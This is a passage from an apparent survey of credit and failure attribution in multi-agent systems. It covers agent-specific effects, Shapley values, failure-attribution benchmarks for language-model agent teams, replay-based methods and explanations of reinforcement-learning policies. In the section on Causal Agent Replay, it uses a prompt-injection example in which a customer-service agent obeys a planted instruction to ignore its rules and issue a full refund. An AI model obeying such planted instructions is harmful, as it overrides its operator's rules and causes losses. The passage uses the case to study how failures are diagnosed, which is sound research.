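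The reactions come from a run in which the action changed and every agent responded freely. Estimating a coalition's value therefore requires three versions of the episode: the recorded one, the one with the new action, and a mixture of the two. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) introduced this construction because an older technique, path-specific effects, produced odd results. That technique follows an effect along chosen links in a causal diagram and cuts the others.

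Suppose the AI's treatment changes, and the clinician takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition, whatever the AI recommends. If we cut the link from the AI's treatment to the patient, the patient's condition never changes, so the clinician has no change to react to and the effect through the clinician is always zero. If we restore the link, the measured effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI. The three-version construction avoids both problems, but it can create mixed runs that the agents would never have produced, such as one in which B walks into a shut door.

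### A planner with no share

The first experiment uses a small grid in which two actors, trained by reinforcement learning, collect and deliver coloured objects. A Llama language model serves as the planner and generates their instructions. Delivering a pink object gives a reward of 180, and a green one 150. Crossing a coloured cell on the way gives a random penalty, which is much smaller if the actor is carrying an object of the same colour.

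In the recorded episode, both actors delivered pink objects and the return was 183.2. Triantafyllou and colleagues made the second actor pick up a green object instead, against the planner's instruction. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point, and in one sampled version of this alternative episode the return was 199.0.

We can use the paper's table of rewards to see why the green object was better in this episode. Each route crosses four coloured cells. With a matching object, the average penalty is 15 for a pink cell and 10 for a green cell. Ignoring the small penalty for each step, pink earns 180 − 60 = 120 on average and green earns 150 − 40 = 110, so the planner's instruction was reasonable. But the second actor drew the highest possible penalty, 25, on all four pink cells and earned 80, while green would have earned at least 90. A positive counterfactual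 effect in one episode therefore doesn't mean that the alternative is the better policy.

The same table shows that the simple sum can even have the wrong sign. If the actor takes the green route with the pink object, or the pink route with the green object, each of the four coloured cells carries a penalty of at least 30, for a total of at least 120 instead of the actual 100. Changing only the reactions or only the object lowers the return, while changing both raises it. The agent-specific and state-specific effects are therefore both negative, although the total effect is positive.

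The Shapley division gives the whole agent-specific effect to the second actor. The first actor gets nothing because it would have behaved the same way whichever object its partner carried. The planner does react, by issuing a new instruction, but its share is also zero because its marginal contribution is zero in every coalition. If only the planner reacts, the second actor repeats its recorded moves and nothing changes. If the second actor reacts, it takes the green route with or without the new instruction, because the method copies its moves from the alternative episode.

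Triantafyllou and colleagues say the planner gets zero because it can't directly influence the environment's state. That is correct, but the second actor took the green route because the planner told it to. The Shapley values here measure the contributions of the agents whose changed actions transmitted the effect to the environment, not the agent that prompted those actions. If a manager only gives instructions, this method will never give the manager a share of the effect of someone else's action, however much the team relies on those instructions.

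A second experiment instead changed the planner's instruction at step 2, so that the planner told the second actor to pick up the green object. The total counterfactual effect was the same, but this time all of it passed through the agents, again through the second actor alone. The state-specific and reverse state-specific effects were both zero, because an instruction affects the grid only if an actor follows it. So the division depends on which action in a chain of causes is changed, even when the final outcome is identical.

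### Dividing the rest among states

The reverse state-specific effect doesn't include agents' reactions, so Triantafyllou and colleagues divide it among the states that follow the changed action. They use intrinsic causal contributions, which measure how much knowing each state's own noise reduces uncertainty about a result. They reveal the noise at each state in order of time, including the noise in the actions taken there. If revealing the noise at one state removes 30% of the variance in $Y_I - Y_a$, that state gets 30% of the effect. They don't average over different orders because the states already have an order in time.

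For the sepsis patient, nearly all of this part goes to the state at step 13. In the grid, it goes to the four states in which the second actor crosses coloured cells, the only places where chance plays a role. These shares show which states one would have to know to predict the effect accurately, which isn't quite the same as where the effect came from. In the shut-door example, nothing is random, so there is no variance to divide and the method can't split the 10.

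### Six hundred failed treatments

The larger experiment uses the sepsis simulator, in which the AI chooses among eight treatments. A treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 failed episodes, tried every alternative action, and kept the 8,728 alternatives with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8. For each one, they calculated the effect through the clinician alone, through the AI alone, and through both.

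The two separate effects missed the combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley values always added up to it, as they must by the efficiency condition, so this doesn't show that the division is the right one. With two agents, the formula is simple:

$$\phi_1 = v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

With two agents, each gets its separate effect plus half of the gap between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects. If the combined effect is 0.80 and the separate effects add up to 0.04, each agent gets 0.38 from the gap, regardless of what either agent did. The nearly equal shares then mostly reflect the symmetry condition. Reporting the gap as well would be more informative.

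The shares also depended on the clinician's trust in the AI, a setting that controls how often the clinician overrides a recommendation. As trust increased, the AI's share of the effect rose and the clinician's fell, reaching zero at complete trust. This is a useful check, although the zero was guaranteed because a clinician who never overrides the AI makes no treatment decisions that could carry an effect.

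In the 2023 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues set trust at 0.6 and looked at changes to the AI's actions that had a total counterfactual effect above 0.8. In close to 40% of these cases, the effect through the clinician alone was above 0.75. So a different recommendation from the AI would often have saved the patient mainly because the clinician would have acted differently later. Someone who saw only the total effect might conclude that the AI had recommended a poor treatment, when the treatment itself made little difference. Both experiments include only failed episodes and actions with large effects, so the percentages don't apply to the simulator's decisions in general.

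### Carrying luck over to another run

All of these effects require an assumption about how the luck of the recorded episode would have applied in a different one. Li and colleagues gave every combination of state and action its own coin. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity instead. One puts the possible values of each variable in a fixed order and requires that a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked result, whatever the circumstances. In symbols, if $X = f(z, u)$, where $z$ stands for the variables that influence $X$ and $u$ is the noise, then

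$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(z, u_1) \le f(z, u_2) \quad \text{for every } z$$

An unlucky draw in one situation is therefore also unlucky in another. On the luck branch of Li and colleagues' task, this is equivalent to using one coin flip for both actions, so changing the last action makes no difference. Similarly, C would have waited again if B had waited.

With more than two possible values, the order chosen for them can change the answer. Suppose C goes left or straight with equal probability when the door is shut, and straight or right with equal probability when it is open. This morning the door was shut and C went straight. If the order is left, straight, right, then C's noise was in the upper half, and C would have gone right with the door open. If the order is straight, left, right, then C's noise was in the lower half, and C would still have gone straight. Both models fit C's policy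 perfectly. Penalties of 5, 15 and 25 have an obvious order, but directions and medical treatments often don't.

Like the assumption of separate coins, this assumption doesn't restrict the environment or the policies, and no amount of ordinary data can confirm it. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that once the orders are fixed, the observed probabilities determine all the agent-specific effects.

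They tested the assumption in a game where six agents move up, down or straight through a network, and where they knew the true causal model. Some wrong orders led to large errors in the estimated effects, but reversing the correct order led to a relatively small one. Reversing an order shouldn't matter at all, because outcomes that shared the same luck under the original order still share it under the reversed one. The small error was presumably sampling error.

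Nobody knows the true orders for the sepsis simulator, so Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated that experiment with five other orders chosen at random. The average shares followed much the same pattern. This supports the conclusions about trust, but the shares for an individual patient could still change a lot with the order, which would make them an unreliable explanation of that patient's treatment.

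One suggestion is to calculate bounds on the counterfactual probabilities instead of single estimates, although the shares would then no longer add up exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) addresses the more common case where one knows neither the exact transition probabilities nor the causal model behind them. Replaying a simulator with its stored random seed avoids assuming an order, but only if the program uses the random numbers in the same way after the action changes.

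### Small teams and long episodes

The sepsis simulator has two agents and the grid has three, so computing the Shapley values required only four and eight coalitions, respectively. For larger teams, Triantafyllou and colleagues point to a sampling method whose number of evaluations grows roughly as $n(\log n)^2$ for $n$ agents. They haven't tested it in this setting.

Each evaluation also requires many simulated runs. The experiments sampled the noise 100 times for each counterfactual effect, and in every run the agents have to choose new actions wherever the state has changed. In the grid experiment, the language model took more than 90% of the computing time, although it was small by current standards and the episode had only about twenty steps. All this computation gives the effect of just one alternative action. Someone who doesn't yet know which action to examine first has to calculate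 the total counterfactual effect of each candidate, as in the sepsis experiment.

Later work has mostly divided other quantities. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to allocate responsibility for the outcomes of a given set of strategies. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines causal models, counterfactuals and Shapley values. Its definitions start from a recorded history of states and actions, but the reported scores are averages over datasets of 20 to 25 episodes. An absent agent is simulated as acting at random for the entire episode, without first inferring the chance events of the recorded run. The scores therefore measure how much better the team does on average with an agent than with a random replacement, as in the experiments of Heuillet and colleagues.

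Even as averages, the scores are hard to assess. In a navigation task with two agents, Weinberg reports Shapley values of 4.87 and 5.33. One part of the paper gives the same numbers for the effects of replacing each agent individually, while another gives 4.20 and 5.80, so it is unclear how much averaging over coalitions changed the scores. The method also estimates the Shapley values by sampling 12 to 15 coalitions, although two agents form only four coalitions and three agents form eight.

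## Which step made a team of language-model agents fail?

Triantafyllou and colleagues start from one chosen action and divide up its effect. The developer of a team of language-model agents usually starts instead from the log of a failed run, perhaps a hundred messages long, and wants to know which message to look at. Researchers call this problem "failure attribution".

### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed runs from 127 teams of agents in a benchmark called Who&When. For each run, the benchmark names the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails, and let $\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that would have followed if step $i$ had been correct. The decisive step is then

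$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

Without the requirement that $i$ be a mistake, the first step would nearly always qualify, because replacing the first message with a complete correct answer would make almost any run succeed.

The definition is counterfactual, but three annotators assigned the labels by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have done. They discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. The benchmark has 126 runs of about nine steps each by automatically assembled teams, and 58 runs of 5 to 130 steps each by Magentic-One, a hand-designed team.

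Language models were poor at reproducing the labels at first. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* reports a best accuracy of 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares the three original prompting methods with random guessing. On the short runs, the prompting methods named the right step 15.9% to 17.8% of the time, against 19.1% for guessing. On the long runs, they scored 5.2% to 6.9%, against 4.2% for guessing.

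By late 2026 methods were much more accurate, but they still picked the wrong step in most long runs. Liao and colleagues' own method reaches a step accuracy of 50.0% on the short runs and 32.8% on the long ones. It has a language model trace how wrong information spread through the run, shortlist up to four steps, and judge whether correcting each would have rescued the run. Newer models get similar results from a simple prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 4.8 to 5 generations, which scored 43% to 52% on short runs and 25% to 39% on long ones. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only part of the benchmark. Their percentages fit 63 short and 28 long runs, so one long run changes the long-run score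 by 3.6 points. Neither comparison includes GPT-6 models, which may do better.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a method is better at identifying causes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the sets of runs it tested. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the labelled step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model itself named it in at most 14.3%. They conclude that the activations contain information that the model's answers leave out. But they trained the classifier on labelled runs, so it too may partly have learned where annotators tend to put the label.

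### Redrawing one step

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the responsible step by rerunning the agents. His example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call causes the harm, but it only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

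To test step $k$, the method proceeds as follows.

1. Record the run. For every step, this includes everything the model had in front of it (its instructions, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages), what it did, and what the tools returned.
2. Restore the situation just before step $k$, with all earlier steps as recorded.
3. Let the same model choose step $k$ again, and let the run continue from there to the end.
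4. Repeat this $K$ times and count the bad outcomes.
5. Compare this failure rate with the outcome of the recorded run, and calculate confidence intervals.

Nobody has to supply a better action, because the new one comes from the agent's own policy. (The software can also force a particular action, change a tool's answer, edit the history or switch to another model.)

The result is how often the run would still fail if the agent could try again from step $k$. It keeps the recorded history before that step fixed and averages over the randomness afterwards. It therefore measures how much a step matters when part of the run is repeated, not whether this particular run would have succeeded with the same later random draws. Shah leaves that question for future work because it is hard to match random numbers between two conversations that have diverged.

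### Why a harmless early step can look guilty

Suppose the customer-service agent falls for the planted instruction 30% of the time and always carries out what it has decided.

| Step redrawn | Failure rate in the reruns | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Decide to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

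Looking up the order did no harm, but resampling that step appears to prevent 70% of failures because it also resamples every later step, including the decision. We therefore can't distinguish the lookup from the decision by the size of the effect.

Shah uses the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here the rule selects the decision, the last step at which another attempt could still make the run succeed.

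The rule works well when a run is lost all at once, but less well when it is lost in stages. Suppose a bad plan at step 3 cuts the chance of success from 90% to 20%, and a slip at step 8 removes the remaining 20%. The rule selects step 8, although step 3 caused most of the drop. The choice also depends on the number of reruns. If a run still has a 5% chance of rescue at some late step, ten reruns will usually all fail and the step will look irrelevant. A thousand reruns would reveal the effect and move the point of commitment later.

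We can avoid both problems by looking at how the chance of success changes from one step to the next. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define $V(h_t)$ as the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from the history $h_t$ after step $t$. The loss at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

In the refund example, $V$ is 0.7 both before and after the lookup, so the loss is 0 at the lookup and 0.7 at the decision. In the bad-plan example, the loss is 0.7 at step 3 and 0.2 at step 8. The losses in a failed run add up to the chance of success at the start, so dividing each loss by that chance gives shares that add up to one. Measuring the losses requires no new kind of experiment, because redrawing step $t$ is the same as continuing from $h_{t-1}$.

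### A failure that needs two bad steps

Suppose a team sends out a wrong payment only if one agent miscopies the amount and a second agent then fails to notice. Each error happens 30% of the time, independently, so the team fails in 9% of runs. In the recorded run, both errors happened. If a failure counts as 1, the difference to explain between this run and the average is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

| Measure | Miscopying | Missed check | Sum |
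|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw one step, keep the other error | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Redraw one step when the other is already redrawn | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Redraw a step and everything after it | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Loss in the chance of success, in order of time | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

If errors were so rare that a redrawn step almost never went wrong, the single-step effects would approach 1 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 0 in the second. As Shah points out, they would then count the blame twice in the first row and not at all in the second. The Shapley values would be 0.5 each in both rows.

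For the Shapley values, the players are the steps, a coalition $S$ is a set of steps kept as recorded, and $v(S)$ is the failure rate when the agents redraw all the other steps. Keeping the miscopied amount raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.3 if the check is redrawn, and from 0.3 to 1 if the missed check is kept. The Shapley value of the miscopied amount is the average of these two increases, 0.21 and 0.7, which is 0.455.

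The losses in order of time use the same game but only the joining order in which the steps happened. They assign most of the blame to the missed check because the team could still have caught the error then. This is useful for deciding when to stop and restart a run. The Shapley value splits the blame evenly between the two errors, which seems fairer when neither could have caused the failure alone. But as with the heavy crate and the light box, an even split doesn't show whether correcting one error would have been enough.

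If either error alone had been enough to ruin the payment, correcting one would not have rescued the run as long as the other still occurred, so no step would be decisive in the sense of Who&When. With the same error rates, each Shapley value would be 0.245, half the difference between certain failure and the team's average failure rate of 51%.

Shah tested his Shapley estimator on a synthetic three-step model in which a bad outcome required two bad steps and the third step had no effect. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for the third. They summed to 0.909, and the exact total was 0.91, so the sampling recovered the known answer in this small test. In the only other test with a known answer, also on a three-step model, the method correctly found the one step that mattered. Neither test shows that the method finds causes in the logs of real teams.

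In real conversations, coalitions can also produce mixed runs like the one in which B walks into a shut door. For example, the checker's recorded reply, "the amount looks right", might follow a redrawn message that contains no amount. Losses in order of time avoid this because they keep only an unbroken beginning of the recorded run.

### What reruns of real agents show

Shen and colleagues provide the most informative evidence from real runs, though they studied single coding agents, not teams. In their main experiment, they took 47 failed attempts by the model Qwen3.6-27B to fix software bugs, on tasks it solved in two to six of eight tries. They restarted each attempt about 331 times in total, from many different points, and compared the resulting chances of success with the "first mistake" named by four language-model judges.

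The judges gave 162 labels. For 107 of them, the measured chance of success didn't drop at the labelled step, and only 7 labels matched the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did somewhat better, but 5 of the annotator's 10 tested labels showed no drop. Most of these measurements used about 16 restarts on each side of a step, so they could easily miss a small drop. Large drops are harder to miss, though, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested had a drop of 0.2 or more.

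A labelled step can still be a mistake, even if the agent usually recovers from it or the run was already lost. But the labels were little use for deciding where to restart. In an offline calculation, restarting at the step suggested by the measured chances raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labelled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs, looking for an action that made the goal impossible to reach, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task.

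Reruns are also reliable only if the starting point is restored accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. The final grades were the same, so this error wouldn't have changed a verdict about success. Still, agreement among reruns doesn't show that they started from the original state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how often restored copies match the original run, and note that Shah reports no such figure.

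### Finding a step that would repair the run

One can give the agent a better step instead of letting it try again. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three small corrections to a step in a failed run. The step counts as causally responsible if at least one correction leads to success.

This measures what would repair the run, which can differ from what went wrong. For example, substituting a correct final answer repairs a run whatever caused the failure. When later steps involve chance, counting the best of three attempts also overstates how often corrections work. If an agent would succeed 30% of the time on any new attempt, at least one of three useless corrections will appear to work in 66% of cases.

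CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks. But it reran the corrected steps only on the programming benchmark, which accounts for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted the outcome. Such predictions were often too optimistic in Lu and colleagues' experiments on imagined removals, so the overall repair rate needs confirmation.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a stricter test. It restores a failed run, replaces one action, and lets the agent continue five times. It compares the success rate of these continuations with that of five more that repeat the agent's original action, and counts only the improvement as a repair.

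In one run, an agent handling a late delivery sent the customer an incomplete e-mail at step 43. Nine of the thirteen models tested rewrote the e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five reruns, compared with one when it sent the original. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none after the original action. The same failure could therefore be repaired at either of two steps. Repeating the original step 42 led to three successes, compared with one after the original e-mail. This suggests that the e-mail lowered the chance of success, though five reruns are too few to be sure.

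A model's skill at repair is also only loosely related to how often it picks the same step as other models. When Canale and Soulis treated the step most often chosen by the other models as the correct label, the ranking of the thirteen models by agreement with that label had a correlation of 0.43 with their ranking by repair.

*AgenTracer* (2025) uses reruns to produce training data. It replaces actions in failed runs with correct ones to see which replacement rescues the run, and it creates more failures by planting errors. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the resulting model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,500 labelled failures. Liao and colleagues list its step accuracy on Who&When as 37.3% for short runs and 20.7% for long ones. Given a new log, the trained model predicts which step caused the failure but doesn't test whether replacing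 that step would rescue the run.

The cause of a failure is easier to establish when the error was planted. *Who&When Pro* (2026) produced 12,326 failures with known labels by exactly replaying the beginning of successful runs and then inserting an error. It is still unclear whether planted errors resemble the ones that agents make by themselves.

### Working from the log alone

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks counterfactual reruns as the strongest evidence of a step's contribution, followed by the flow of information and then indirect signs of progress. But reruns are expensive, and they may be impossible if the agents have sent real e-mails or spent real money. Two methods that use Shapley values try to do without them.

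Shah describes the first, by Ma and colleagues (2025), as a combination of Shapley values and causal discovery from logs. Causal discovery uses statistical patterns in recorded data to infer which variables influence others. Several causal models can fit the same patterns, as the ordinary and the rigged coin bet did, so the answer depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the logs. Even with the right causal diagram, influences estimated across many logs describe how much an agent's or a step's performance tends to matter, but they don't by themselves establish what caused one failure or what would repair it.

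Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the content of a single log. A language model starts from the parts of the final answer that earn points and traces each one back through the messages that supplied it. This shows which sets of agents were sufficient to produce each part. The value of a coalition is then

$$v(S) = \sum_k \omega_k f_k(S)$$

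where $\omega_k$ is the number of points for part $k$, and $f_k(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains a sufficient set of agents for that part and 0 otherwise. Shapley's formula divides the total. If B finds the key evidence and E turns it into the answer, B and E get half each, and an agent whose summary nobody used gets nothing.

Jiang and colleagues prove that these shares equal the ordinary Shapley values if a coalition's result depends only on who is in it, the log records every relevant flow of information, and the order of the contributions doesn't matter. For a three-agent medical question-answering team, the method's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from running the coalitions. The method used 85.7% fewer model calls, as expected when one run replaces seven.

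The conditions are hard to meet because a log contains only what the agents did. On the delivery morning, the log would show that A opened the door and B carried the parcel, but not that C could have replaced B, so the shares would be 5, 5 and 0. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that different language models may trace the same log differently, although the shares were similar in their experiments.

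The method measures where the content of this answer came from. That can help a developer trace a false statement to the agent that introduced it, but it doesn't show whether the team would have succeeded without that statement, or how often the same thing would happen again. Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little content but whose failure did a lot of damage. A checker that should have objected but stayed silent is a likely example, since its silence adds nothing to the answer that the method could trace.

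## Can Shapley values explain why an agent chose an action?

The warehouse manager's fourth question was why B chose to lift the parcel. The natural players for this question are the features of what B observed before it acted, such as whether the door was open, where the parcel was and how full B's battery was.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek worked out what such a calculation can explain, and they extended the theory in 2025. Their examples have only one agent, but the calculation also works for one member of a team if we treat the other agents as part of that member's environment.

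### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

A coalition $C$ is now a set of features that the agent knows, while the rest are hidden. A policy normally needs all the features, so somebody has to decide how the agent acts without some of them. In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states that the agent visits. For action $a$ in state $s$, the behaviour game is

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a|S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

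Here $S$ is a state drawn in proportion to how often the agent visits it, and the condition keeps only states that match $s$ on the known features. The formula gives the agent's actual probability of taking $a$ in $s$ when all features are known, and its average probability of taking $a$ over all the states it visits when none are.

The outcome game measures the expected return instead. The agent acts on partial information whenever it is in state $s$, and follows its usual policy everywhere else. If $\mu_C$ is this mixed policy and $G$ is the return, then

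$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\bigl[G \mid S_0 = s\bigr]$$

The prediction game concerns an estimate $\hat V(s)$ of the expected return, made by the agent or by an observer:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Hiding a feature in the prediction game changes the forecast but not what the agent does.

### A car at two junctions

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three games with a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. The sign at the second points left and gives the distance as 2 miles. Each action has a reward of −1 and reaching the destination adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also lead to the destination, by an equally long route. Turning right at the second would take the car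 off the map and end the episode with a return of −1.

The car passes each junction once, so without any information it turns right half the time. It can tell which junction it is at from either the direction or the distance. So at the first junction, the probability of turning right is 0.5 with no features and 1 with either or both. Each feature raises the probability by 0.5 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

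The outcome at the first junction is always 8, so both features get zero. At the second junction, a car without information goes the wrong way half the time, so its expected return is (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Either feature alone raises this to 9, so each gets 2.5. For predictions, the forecast without any features is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9.

| Sign | Feature | Behaviour (turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
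|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | Direction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Right, 10 miles | Distance | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Direction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Distance | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The first sign influences which way the car turns but has no effect on the return. Someone who looked only at outcomes would conclude that the car ignored the sign. If they looked only at behaviour, they might pay to maintain a sign that saves no time.

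An accurate observation can also get negative credit. In another example, an agent on a small grid should move east from one square and north from all the others. On one of the "north" squares, knowing the row but not the column raises the chance of a wrong move from 1/7 to 1/3, because the "east" square is in the same row. This lowers the expected return from 6.83 to 6.5 and gives the row a Shapley value of −0.17. But the agent knew both coordinates and moved correctly, so knowing the row did no harm. The negative value comes from a coalition that never occurred, in which the agent knows only the row, just as B gets credit for what it would do in a team without A.

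### What was wrong with earlier uses

Before 2023, several researchers applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley explanations, to agents that controlled traffic lights, drones and other systems. Some applied it to the agent's value function and others to its policy.

According to Beechey and colleagues, Shapley values computed from a value function explain neither behaviour nor performance. Their first example is a grid of four squares where the best move is always north. The expected return is 8 from the lower two squares and 9 from the upper two. On a lower square, the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5 because knowing it lowers the expected return from 8.5 to 8, although it never changes the agent's move.

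Tic-Tac-Toe shows the reverse. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the forecast is always zero and every square gets zero credit, even the opponent's two marks that show the agent where it has to block. In the outcome game, these two marks get the most credit.

Applying Shapley values to the policy explains an agent's behaviour, but Beechey and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain the agent's performance. They also found a problem with averaging the actions themselves. If left is action 1, straight on is action 2 and right is action 3, the average of left and right is straight on. Averaging the probabilities of the actions avoids this.

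The 2025 paper accepts explanations of the value function as explanations of predictions, so that part of their criticism was mainly about how people had interpreted the Shapley values. Their remaining objection, that SHAP treats features as independent and so evaluates the agent in states that can't occur, is harder to settle.

### Hiding a feature is not the same as covering a sign

Suppose the car reads the direction and ignores the distance, as Beechey and colleagues first describe it. Their behaviour game still gives the distance half the credit for the right turn, because the car only ever sees "10 miles" together with an arrow pointing right. This is a mistake, because the distance is correlated with the turn but does not cause it.

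If we instead draw the hidden features independently of the known ones, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. That is correct for this car, but the calculation includes signs the car never sees, such as "right, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over real states because a policy's response to an impossible state may be meaningless, and because neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some extent. Averaging over real states is sensible for finding which information predicts the action, but it is the wrong choice for finding which information the car responded to.

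Neither calculation shows what the car would do if mud covered the sign. The car would then receive an unusual input, perhaps one that never appeared in training, and its response could be anything. Beechey and colleagues prove that their average has the lowest mean squared error of any approximation to the original policy that uses only the known features, but the car doesn't compute that average. An engineer can find out how the car responds to a muddy sign by showing the policy one, which takes little compute because the rest of the episode doesn't have to be run.

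### A probability or a decision?

The behaviour values do belong to one state. They are only useful for single states, because a feature's average contribution to an action over all visited states is always zero, as Beechey and colleagues prove. In the car example, the direction contributes +0.25 to turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

If the policy is random, however, the behaviour values explain the probability of the action, not the choice. Suppose B lifts the parcel with a probability of 0.8 if the door is open and 0.3 if it is shut. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and lifts if the number is below that probability. This morning the door was open and B lifted. If it drew 0.2, it would have lifted with the door shut too, so the open door made no difference. If it drew 0.5, it lifted only because the door was open. The door makes the difference in 62.5%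 of lifts with the door open (0.5/0.8), but its Shapley value is the same every time. Explaining an individual lift requires the stored random number and knowledge of how the program uses it.

The outcome values divide an expected return, so they don't explain an individual result either.

Most evidence for the method comes from small games where one can check the values against intuition. The largest exact calculation was for Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, which has about 175,000 states and 65,536 coalitions of squares. In two successive positions, most of the credit for both behaviour and outcome went to the one square whose clue revealed the location of the second mine. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduced FastSVERL, a faster approximation for larger problems.

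Agreement with intuition is a weak test of an explanation, as an error in the 2023 paper shows. Beechey and colleagues reported that in a game where a taxi has to collect a passenger, the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to performance than its x coordinate, and they gave a plausible reason involving pick-ups in the wrong place. Two years later they corrected this because they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They now warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and that any interpretation of the values has to be tested.

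### Why this action and not that one?

People often ask why an agent chose one action over a particular alternative. Shi and Liu (2025), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, address this by using the difference between two actions as the result to divide. In the 2024 version of the work, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, one such game compares the expected returns of the chosen action $a$ and the alternative $b$:

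$$v(C) = Q_C(s,a) - Q_C(s,b)$$

$Q_C$ comes from a policy trained with only the features in $C$. By linearity, a feature's contrastive value is its Shapley value for $a$ minus its Shapley value for $b$, and the numbers in the 2024 paper agree with this up to rounding. The subtraction is useful because it removes anything that affects both actions equally. If being close to the destination raises the value of every action by the same amount, it is no reason to choose one over another.

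Like the COMA advantage, this difference averages over later chance events instead of holding the noise of a recorded episode fixed, so despite its name it is not a counterfactual in the sense of a structural causal model. In the ordinary bet on a coin, the difference between guessing heads and guessing tails would be zero, even for someone who had just guessed heads and lost. Li and colleagues use "counterfactual" for a comparison with a recorded episode, while Shi and Liu use it for a comparison between two available actions.

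The contrast can also miss the reason for the choice. With the whole sign visible at the first junction, turning left and turning right both have an expected return of 8, so the difference is zero, yet the car always turns right. A difference in expected return explains a choice only if the agent chooses by comparing expected returns, and even then it can't explain how the agent breaks a tie. In the car example, we could instead subtract each feature's behaviour value for turning left from its value for turning right. Each feature contributes 0.25 to turning right and −0.25 to turning left, so its contrastive value is 0.5.

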